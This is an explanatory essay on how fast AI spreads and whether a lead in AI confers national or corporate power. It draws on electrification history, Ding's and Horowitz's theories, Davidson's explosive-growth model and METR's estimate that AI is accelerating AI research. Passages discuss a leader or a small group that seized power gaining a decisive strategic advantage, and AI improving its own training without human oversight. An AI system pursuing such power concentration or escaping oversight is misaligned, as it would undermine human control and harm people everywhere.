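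The breadth of the growth fits both explanations. Comparing industries gives better evidence, because productivity growth tended to rise more in those that adopted unit drive faster. From this, David and Wright estimated that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. Growth had risen by about 4.8 points, so electricity may explain half of the increase. Much of the rest could come from Henry Ford's assembly line, which other firms copied, and from higher wages. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and labour cost 50 to 70 per cent more in real terms than ten years earlier, so employers had to use it more carefully.

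Another complaint is that the category has grown too large. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar include waterwheels, railways, lasers and the factory system. David and Wright worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand". In a 2005 book, *Economic Transformations*, Lipsey and his co-authors counted about two dozen such technologies since the beginnings of farming. They defend the category, defining it by what a technology can do and how widely people use it. They argue that a new general-purpose technology need not cause a slowdown or a surge, and that total factor productivity is a poor measure of technological change.

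Their defence is convincing as a matter of definition, because steam clearly let people do things they could not do before, whatever it added to growth in 1800. But a category that fits any pattern of growth is no basis for predicting how long the next technology will take. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found clear differences even between electricity and information technology. Electricity spread more broadly through the economy and came with a milder productivity slowdown. For AI, these earlier cases are therefore more useful for identifying causes of delay, such as old buildings and scarce skills, than for predicting a fixed number of years.

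### How fast is AI spreading?

People have taken up AI much faster than they took up earlier technologies. Surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that by August 2025, less than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, about 55 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. The comparable figures are about 20 per cent for personal computers three years after the first IBM model, and 30 per cent for the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic. Electric lighting took about twenty years to reach 3 per cent of homes.

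The comparison somewhat overstates AI's spread. A household had to pay for wiring before it could turn on an electric lamp, while most people could open a chatbot on a phone they already owned. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month also counts as a user. AI had spread less far when measured by time, with American workers using it for about 6 per cent of their working hours.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of businesses using AI rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to nearly 10 per cent two years later. The bureau then broadened the question to cover every business function, and the figure was about 18 per cent around the start of 2026. Older kinds of AI had spread further in some industries. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8 per cent of manufacturing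 plants already used some AI in 2021, though most used it very little.

AI's contribution to productivity so far may be large by historical standards, although *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes it as modest. Bick and his colleagues estimated from workers' reports of time saved that generative AI could have raised American productivity by up to 1.3 per cent between ChatGPT's release and August 2025. That is nearly half a percentage point a year, close to what electricity added annually over three decades and more than steam ever did. But the estimate assumes that workers used the saved time productively. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in occupations where chatbots are useful and matched their answers to official records. The workers reported saving about 3 per cent of their time on average, but the records showed no significant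 change in their pay or hours.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports something like a J-curve, in which productivity falls before it rises, among factories that adopted AI early. It compares tens of thousands of American manufacturing businesses using surveys from 2017 and 2021. Plants that used considerably more AI than average were at first about 1.3 per cent less productive than similar plants. A method meant to separate cause from correlation gave a loss of about 44 per cent, but only for plants that were close to not adopting AI at all. Because the estimates are so far apart, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

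These losses were real and not just gaps in the statistics. Unfinished goods piled up and firms had to buy new robots. Older plants suffered most, and about half of their loss was linked to giving up management routines that had worked well. Early adopters later grew faster on average, especially the younger ones, but this result leaves out businesses that failed, so it makes adoption look safer than it was. The data also predate ChatGPT, and AI that inspects parts or predicts demand may be harder to fit into a factory than a chatbot is into an office.

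### Could AI do the reorganising itself?

In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building products with them, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. A better model speeds up the first step but does little for the last. In dangerous or heavily regulated work, people also need evidence that a system is safe, which takes time to collect. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but an independent study found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

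Critics of this view reply that AI can help with its own adoption, which earlier technologies couldn't do. An AI system can write software, draft a new procedure and teach people to follow it, whereas an electric motor could not design a factory or train the staff. Kishtainy calls AI a new method of invention, so it could also help create the products that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's inventors wait for. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects that firms will be able to bring in AI much like a new remote employee, with its own access to email and documents. Such a system would need far less reorganisation than today's tools, so firms might skip the awkward earlier versions and the economic effect would arrive in a jump.

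How much time AI saves depends on which steps it can speed up. Suppose a change like electrification takes forty years, half of it spent on design, programming and training. If AI does that work ten times as fast, it takes two years instead of twenty. The other half still takes twenty, so the whole change takes twenty-two years. Speeding up the same work a hundredfold would save less than two more years. To go much faster, people would also have to shorten the remaining steps, such as building power stations, changing laws and persuading managers to give up authority.

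Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong where those steps dominate, as in hospitals and courts. Kishtainy makes a similar point about physical work, such as cutting hair or looking after toddlers. The argument is weaker where a new firm can compete without the old ones having to change. The younger factories in McElheran's study had fewer established routines to change, and a software company that starts with AI doesn't have to wait for an old building to wear out. Such competition could spread new methods by replacing slow organisations, though customers and regulators would still limit its speed.

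The delays have been getting shorter. Steam took about eighty years from Watt's patent to its largest effect on growth, electricity about forty from the first power stations, and computers about twenty-five from the microprocessor to the growth surge of the late 1990s. Three cases are too few for a forecast, but together with the rapid uptake of chatbots, they make a delay of ten to twenty years more plausible for AI than one of forty years, even if AI does nothing to speed up its own adoption.

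*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests of whether AI is following the older pattern. One is whether labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Another is whether AI systems substantially improve their own training without human oversight, which some economists think could make growth accelerate. The self-improvement test is more useful for judging a lead in power, because it concerns work inside a single laboratory. An AI company could reorganise its own research around AI in months, while most hospitals and factories were still deciding which AI tools to buy.

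## Does the inventor or the best adopter gain power?

An AI laboratory could benefit from its own invention years before the rest of its country does, but political scientists disagree about whether this head start makes a country powerful. Some look at which country dominates the newest industries. Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, looks at how widely a country uses a new technology. Michael Horowitz looks at what armed forces must pay and change to use it.

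### New industries and ordinary engineers

According to leading-sector theory, a country rises by getting into a fast-growing new industry first and keeping rivals out for a while. It earns monopoly profits on its exports, which help pay for research and armed forces, and it loses ground once others copy the industry. Britain seems to fit the theory, since cotton goods made up about half of its exports in the 1830s, when it was the leading industrial power. In a review of Ding's work, the IMF (2024) credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularizing the theory.

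In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding rejects the view that the inventor gains the most power. He explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that nearly every part of an economy can use a general-purpose technology such as electricity, so a country gains most by spreading it widely. If a new industry makes up 4 per cent of an economy and doubles its output, national output rises by 4 per cent. A technology that raises output by only 10 per cent in industries that make up 70 per cent of the economy adds 7 per cent.

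Each industry has to adapt such a technology to its own work, and a few brilliant scientists can't do that for every factory. Ding therefore expects the winner to be the country that trains many ordinary engineers and keeps them in touch with researchers. He tests this on three industrial revolutions.

In the first, Ding follows the spread of machinery through British industry. France had excellent scientists and better engineering schools, and in 1799 a Frenchman, Louis-Nicolas Robert, patented a machine that made paper in a continuous sheet. But English engineers made it a commercial success. Britain had more mechanics and machine-builders, who trained as apprentices and later also in hundreds of mechanics' institutes. Ding adds that Britain pulled clearly ahead of its rivals as machines spread to other industries, well after cotton boomed.

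In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, and by 1913 its firms made more than four-fifths of all synthetic dyes. The United States led in using machine tools to mass-produce goods such as sewing machines and bicycles. American colleges trained many practical mechanical engineers, who agreed on standard sizes for parts such as screws. By the early twentieth century American factories produced more than one and a half times as much per worker as German ones.

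In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, and by 1988 they sold about half of the world's computer chips, so many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. But American universities had set up computer science departments earlier and trained more software engineers, and American shops, banks and factories used computers more. Productivity growth rose in the United States in the late 1990s, while Japan's economy stagnated.

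These cases are good evidence that leading a glamorous industry is not enough. They are less conclusive about the importance of engineers, because each winner had other advantages. Britain had cheap coal, the United States had a huge home market, and Japan's share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s. Ding also compared countries statistically and found that those with more training in software engineering tended to adopt computers faster. This supports the case for engineers, though richer countries can usually afford more of both.

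A narrow lead can also matter more in war than in peacetime growth. When the First World War began, the British navy cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrates it needed for explosives. German chemists had recently learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and without that process Germany would probably have run short of ammunition long before 1918.

### What an army has to change

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and how much reorganisation it requires. If an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, rich states copy it. If it is cheap but disruptive, young and flexible organisations have an advantage over established ones. An innovation that is both expensive and disruptive, such as the aircraft carrier, spreads to very few states, and its best user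 can stay ahead for decades.

Suicide bombing is Horowitz's clearest test of organisational change because it costs very little. Hezbollah began using it in Lebanon soon after the group formed in the early 1980s. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque group ETA had more experience and plenty of explosives, but their members had built their standing on other skills, and neither took it up. Fatah, an older Palestinian organisation, adopted it only after newer rivals had used it for years. Horowitz found that older groups were generally less likely to adopt it. Age can't be the whole explanation, since the IRA and ETA also depended on supporters whom such attacks might have repelled.

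### How electricity changed armed forces

Horowitz studied particular innovations, whereas *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) examines how a general-purpose technology affects armed forces as a whole, using electricity as the test case. Electricity had many military uses, with no single decisive one. Searchlights helped defend forts at night, electric circuits let one officer fire a ship's guns together, and wireless let admirals direct fleets they could not see.

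Many people had expected something more dramatic. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 waves of electricity would destroy everything across hundreds of miles. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, mistakenly wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use.

The changes also came late. The British navy began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half of its battle fleet had centrally directed firing. Radar became important in the Second World War, half a century after Heinrich Hertz showed that objects reflect radio waves. Part of the delay supports Horowitz's argument. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it for normal operations, because captains were used to sole command at sea and did not want orders from the shore.

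Electricity also had a large effect through factories, because electric motors made mass production easier. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes when the First World War began, and by the end its factories were making 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe attribute such increases in large part to cheap electricity, though governments were also spending enormous sums on weapons.

They conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry, and they compare Britain with Russia. Russia pioneered radio jamming, using it against the Japanese navy in 1904, but it had no leading electrical companies of its own and few trained electricians. At the battle of Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two Russian armies had just 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted Russian marching orders sent by radio and took about 100,000 prisoners.

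To check that Russia was not bad at everything, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which need a smaller group of specialists. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best were as good as foreign ones. But poverty alone might explain both results, because a poor country can concentrate its money and skilled people on 18 submarines much more easily than it can equip an army of millions with telephones.

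Germany's electrical industry was at least as strong as Britain's, yet the British navy read German signals throughout the First World War, partly because the Russians had recovered a codebook from a wrecked German cruiser and sent Britain a copy. A strong industry seems to have been necessary for using electricity well, but it did not determine which of the well-equipped countries won.

Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow a similar course. They think people pay too much attention to autonomous weapons and too little to intelligence, logistics, communications and factories, where many smaller improvements could add up to more. If AI takes as long as electricity did, starting from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that adoption may be getting faster, and the rapid spread of chatbots since they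 wrote makes their date look late. Armies' current use of AI to guide drones still fits their view, because navies had searchlights decades before electricity changed much else.

Ding and Dafoe also disagree with Horowitz about who will benefit. Horowitz suggested in 2018 that AI might narrow the military gap between the United States and other countries, because he expects commercial technology to spread fast. But he thought the cost of computing could limit the most advanced systems to the rich. Ding and Dafoe reply that an army did not become electrified just by buying a dynamo. The two positions are fairly compatible if weaker armed forces can soon get AI models but take much longer to use them throughout their work.

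### Why late adopters fell further behind

The history of poor countries shows how large the difference between getting a technology and using it can be. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. They separated the adoption lag, which is the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, from the intensity of use, which is how much of it the country uses for the size of its economy. In simplified form, they fitted this curve to each technology in each country:

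ln(use) = a + bt + c × ln(t − τ − D).

Here *t* is the year, *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag. A longer lag moves the curve to the right. Lighter use lowers *a*, which moves the whole curve down, so the country stays behind even decades after the technology arrives.

The average lag fell from 130 years for spinning machinery invented in 1779 to 6 years for the internet. Lags fell faster outside the West (a group in which Comin and Mestieri include Japan), but the gap in intensity widened. Their fitted trends give these figures:

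| Year of invention | Lag in the West | Lag elsewhere | Intensity elsewhere, compared with the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

A poor country could therefore get a new technology only three years after a rich one and still gain much less from it. In 1820 average income in the West was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times as high. That ratio grew by a factor of about 3.9. In the model, differences in when countries adopted technologies and how heavily they used them produce a factor of 2.9. Comin and Mestieri find that late arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century and light use explains the divergence in the twentieth. They do not try to explain why use was so light. Their method assumes that each technology follows a curve of the same basic shape everywhere, which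 held up in most of their checks.

Britain and Mali are an extreme example. Income per head in Britain was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. The 1800 figure is rough, because nobody has a direct estimate for Mali before 1950. Technology is only part of the reason the gap widened, since colonial rule, war and the lack of a coast also held Mali back. Limited electricity helps explain why technology is used lightly there. Mobile phones are common, but about half the population has no electricity at home, and a business without reliable power can't do much with a computer.

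Newer technologies may be spreading more evenly. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the research to 31 technologies and found that developing countries still used them about half as intensively as advanced countries on average, but that the gap was closing for technologies invented after 1990. However, the only post-1990 technologies in the data were three generations of mobile network, and the paper measured their use by counting the people who lived within reach of a signal. Someone can live near a 4G mast without owning a phone. The finding is therefore good evidence that networks now reach poor countries quickly, but little evidence about whether people there use them as productively as people in rich countries do.

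### The United States and China in 2026

If leading-sector theory is right, the United States is well placed, because American companies make the strongest AI models and design the most advanced AI chips. The US government has restricted sales of such chips to China since October 2022, which makes sense if a few years of monopoly are valuable. The profits are harder to protect, because several Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Even if these models are some months behind the best American ones, they limit what American companies can charge for routine work.

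Many users of Chinese open-weight AI models are American. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) covers a 20 November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two committees in the House of Representatives. The chairs say that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash, choose Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

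If Ding is right, the United States gains when DoorDash works better with a Chinese model, much as Britain gained from a French paper machine. China gains less from inventing the model than from using it in its own factories and offices. Relying on a foreign model is still a security risk, since a company may not find a hidden flaw in it. A ban limited to sensitive work would reduce that risk and preserve most of the economic benefit.

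Ding concluded in 2024 that the United States was better placed than China to spread AI through its economy. As a rough measure of where students could get adequate training, he counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found far more in the United States. China produces more elite researchers. The think tank MacroPolo found that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, though many of those who studied in China had moved to America.

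China has since been working on the weakness that Ding identified. Hundreds of its universities have opened AI degrees since 2018, and in August 2025 the government set a target of more than 70 per cent use of AI devices and agents by 2027. By mid-2025 about 515 million people in China, or 36.5 per cent of the population, had used generative AI, compared with about 55 per cent of American adults under 65 that summer. The true gap is smaller, because the American figure leaves out children and older people. China may be ahead in factories. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world's total, while the United States installed about 34,000. Many of those robots use little AI, but it is easier to add AI to a factory that already has robots and people who can maintain them.

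The American advantage in spreading AI therefore looks smaller than it did when Ding wrote, and it probably varies by industry. The United States seems to be ahead in software and office work, while China has the better base in manufacturing, which would matter more in a long war.

The United States and China can both easily afford military AI, so under Horowitz's theory what matters most is which armed forces will reorganise to use it. Open-weight models lower the price for everyone else. China's commanders share authority with political officers, and software that lets junior officers decide faster could upset that arrangement. Chinese forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so they have had few chances to find out which of their habits no longer work. American forces have more recent experience but are attached to expensive crewed ships and aircraft. In 2023 the Pentagon promised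 to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years, but by the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds.

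## Could a lead in AI widen by itself?

Armies and companies take up new tools about as fast as people can change their habits, but some researchers think a lead in AI could grow much faster. They point to three differences from earlier inventions. A trained AI model is a computer file, so its owner can make a thousand equally skilled copies almost at once, whereas England needed decades to build up its pool of longbowmen. AI can do research, which speeds up work on other technologies. It can also help improve AI itself. Engineers used each generation of machine tools and computers to build the next, but people still had to do the designing.

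### What six months could be worth

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes the best-known case that a lead in AI could widen by itself. Bostrom compared the gap between the leading project and the next one with the length of the takeoff, the time AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past technology races, the runner-up usually followed within a few months to a few years. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. If it lasts days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts, and Bostrom thought it could then have a decisive strategic advantage. A takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome.

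The same comparison works in years of progress:

value of the lead = length of the lead × speed-up.

If AI makes progress ten times as fast, a project that is six months ahead of its rival will be ahead by five years' worth of progress at the old pace. If progress is a hundred times as fast, the lead will be fifty years' worth, roughly the time between the muskets of the 1840s and the Maxim guns of 1893. The rival may speed up just as much when it reaches the same point, but it will get there six months later and so stay five or fifty years' worth of progress behind.

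This arithmetic holds only if the rival learns nothing from the leader, and it covers only the kind of work that has sped up. For example, a company that improves its algorithms ten times as fast cannot speed up the building of power stations by as much.

### Davidson's model of explosive growth

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Countries have recently doubled their output about every thirty years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same.

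Davidson expects this to change if AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then turn output into more workers by building chips and robots, and these would produce more output and more inventions. The bigger the economy, the faster it would grow, which is often called explosive growth. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output, Y:

dY/dt = kY².

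Dividing by Y² and integrating gives 1/Y = 1/Y₀ − kt, where Y₀ is output at the start, and so

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t).

Suppose that k is 0.001 and that two countries start with outputs of 25 and 20.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's yearly growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's yearly growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 2.5% | 20 | 2% | 1.25 |
| 20 | 50 | 5% | 33 | 3.3% | 1.5 |
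| 30 | 100 | 10% | 50 | 5% | 2 |
| 36 | 250 | 25% | 71 | 7% | 3.5 |
| 39 | 1,000 | 100% | 91 | 9% | 11 |

The follower reaches an output of 25 in year 10 and from then on repeats what the leader did ten years earlier. Its delay stays at ten years, but that delay makes a larger and larger difference in output.

The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 40, which is impossible, so growth must slow before then. Suppose both economies stop growing at 1,000. The leader gets there in year 39 and the follower in year 49, and then they are equal again. Davidson recognises that such a lead could be temporary. He suggests that a country might make it permanent by claiming resources in space while it is ahead, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

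### Trade, chips and copying

Davidson then considers four objections, the first of which is trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so to widen its lead, a country has to be larger than all the others combined. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. To prevent that, it would need more than half of world output, which Davidson finds plausible for a country that leads in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

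But a bare majority would give little advantage. With 51 per cent against 49 and the same value of k, the larger bloc would be only about ten months ahead. It would pull far ahead only in the last weeks before the formula breaks down, and a few copied inventions could cancel that lead.

No country is self-sufficient either. The most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, along with materials and skills from many other places. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy were doubling every year, it could regain its earlier output in about nineteen months. But the losses might not be equal. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two-thirds of its output while the others lost one-third of theirs, its share would fall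 to about 43 per cent.

Davidson takes the objection about diffusion most seriously. Followers can copy technologies that the leader has to invent. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, even a published graph of its performance made it easier for others to build similar systems. Customers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use, and engineers can take apart a robot to copy it.

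The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad, because AI is worth most when combined with factories, materials and workers, most of which are in other countries. Davidson gives the example of American AI systems that tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories. The robots would then be in Germany, where they could build more robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban very profitable sales, and Chinese companies might take the customers.

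The last objection is that if 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the original group. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc of countries together, and a single country has a government that can stop its regions from breaking away.

He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power might also try.

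A single company would have a harder task. Davidson supposes that it has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If the company's assets doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If they doubled once a year, which was his estimate for the period just after AGI, it would have about $1.7 trillion over the same period. He later wrote that he had come to find faster doubling more plausible, because the AI doing the work might by then be well beyond AGI.

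### Would secrets get easier to keep?

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about diffusion, arguing that people leak, spy and copy at human speed. If the leader is progressing a hundred times as fast as normal, a rival's engineers may still need a year to take apart a new product and learn to make it, by which time it would be badly out of date. He also expected fewer leaks, because few or no people would need to know the important secrets once AI systems did the research. He thought the owner could stop its AI systems from leaking more easily than it could stop an industry of employees. On these assumptions, even a small country with a lead of months could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

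Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up about as much as inventing does, because a copier starts with more clues. Suppose copying a product normally takes a year. If only the leader speeds up tenfold, the copier falls ten years' worth of progress behind, measured at the old pace. If copying also speeds up tenfold, it takes about five weeks, and the copier stays one year's worth behind.

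The dispute therefore depends on how good the follower's AI is. Kokotajlo thinks a system six months behind during a very rapid takeoff would be far too slow to help much. Davidson granted that this was plausible, but doubted that the leader could build enough factories before its rivals got similar AI. A company such as ASML could also wait for those rivals and refuse to sell its knowledge cheaply. Kokotajlo is right that spying would get harder if people no longer did the research. But secrecy matters less for products that the leader chooses to sell, and Davidson's point about the profits from selling them is stronger as long as several companies are competing.

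### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Some evidence came in November 2026 from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had given METR access to internal data on its research. A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing test results, computing budgets, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI.

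The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, because it could help other developers. Outsiders can't check the main reasons for the conclusion as a result. The redactions show that a leading company is already trying to slow diffusion without a government order.

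If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI improves through more computing power and through better software. Suppose that each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Better software in turn takes both labour (L) and computing power for experiments (C). In a simple model where the two matter equally,

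speed of software progress ∝ √(L × C).

With no extra computing power, tripling the speed of AI progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of about four to nine times, then raises the estimate to roughly ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve. Cotra warns that if the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

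Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He thinks the findings make self-reinforcing progress more likely and count against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without faster growth in computing power. But they do not rule out that a shortage of computing power could cap progress at several times today's pace.

Such a cap could also come from work that AI does badly. A commenter discussing an analysis by Thomas Kwa points out that if coding takes up half of researchers' time, speeding it up can at most double their output. Judgement is a likely candidate for the half that AI doesn't speed up. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A doubled pace could therefore be the start of a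 longer acceleration or close to the limit. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, which favours further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

The pace of progress in Anthropic's models doubled in late 2025, perhaps only because the company had caught up with a method that OpenAI already used. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier near-doubling of the pace to April 2024, around the time that companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread with new posts in late 2026, points out that this earlier speed-up was mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025.

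That would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It would also make the finding an example of diffusion, with the follower taking about a year and a half to match the leader's speed. METR's team saw the hidden evidence and still attributed most of the current pace to AI, so the simpler explanation probably doesn't account for the whole speed-up. But outsiders can't tell how much of it that explanation does account for.

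### Seven times faster at predicting code

Another measure, pretraining loss, gave a more striking result. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since 2022 on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next piece of code rose by 2 per cent a year before the change and by 17 per cent a year after it.

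The factor of seven is weaker evidence of self-improvement than it appears. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, loss would drop steeply for a while and then return to a slower decline. Less than a year of data is too little to tell a short catch-up from a lasting change.

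Loss also doesn't measure everything that makes a model useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he notes that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write working programs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies set limits on loss and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. If the leader alone paused at such a limit, its lead would shrink by roughly the length of the pause.

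### How far behind are the followers?

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of how quickly AI capabilities spread. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the release of each open-weight model and the first day that a publicly available closed model had scored as well.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
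|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 175 |

The lag grows between releases. On 3 December 2026, a month after its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model but was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a similar lag of about four months, both on Epoch AI's index and by the length of tasks that models can complete.

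The figures probably understate the real lead, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that including Anthropic's unreleased models raises its estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The leaders could be pulling away even if followers stay a steady few months behind. In Davidson's model, the follower's delay stays the same while the gap in output becomes enormous. To show that diffusion was keeping the gap from growing, the lag would have to shrink as progress sped up. For now the gap is modest. If the pace has doubled, a three-month lag equals six months of progress at the old rate, far less than the fifty years in Kokotajlo's example.

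Some dangerous skills have spread quickly. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's results on a test of exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, and K3.1 Pro, released only months later, solved 81 per cent. A version trained with material on cyberattacks left in solved 90.5 per cent. According to the company's Kimi blog, K3.1 Pro is the old model with much more second-stage training, so the gain did not require a new pretrained model. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models at hacking. Even so, to keep a lasting monopoly on this skill, a country would have had to stop a foreign company from more than doubling its score in a few months.

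### Bottlenecks and computing power

Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave one reason in a 2017 paper. When one activity becomes very productive, its products get cheap and its share of the economy shrinks, so growth depends on the activities that are still slow. Farming is now so productive that it makes up only about 1 per cent of American output, and doubling its productivity again would add little. If AI made all software free, people would still need houses, electricity and nursing care.

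In 2024 Daron Acemoglu added up the tasks that AI could make cheaper and estimated that it would raise American total factor productivity by less than 1 per cent over ten years. That already looks too low if Bick and his colleagues are right about the gains so far. The argument about slow activities is harder to dismiss, because it fails only if AI and robots can do nearly everything, as Davidson assumes. Even then, mines and power stations would take time to build.

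Bottlenecks usually help followers, who can catch up while the leader waits. A shortage of computing power is different, because the leader may own most of the supply. In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the machines' total performance and China about 15 per cent, although their data covered only a fraction of the world's machines. Companies owned about 80 per cent of the total.

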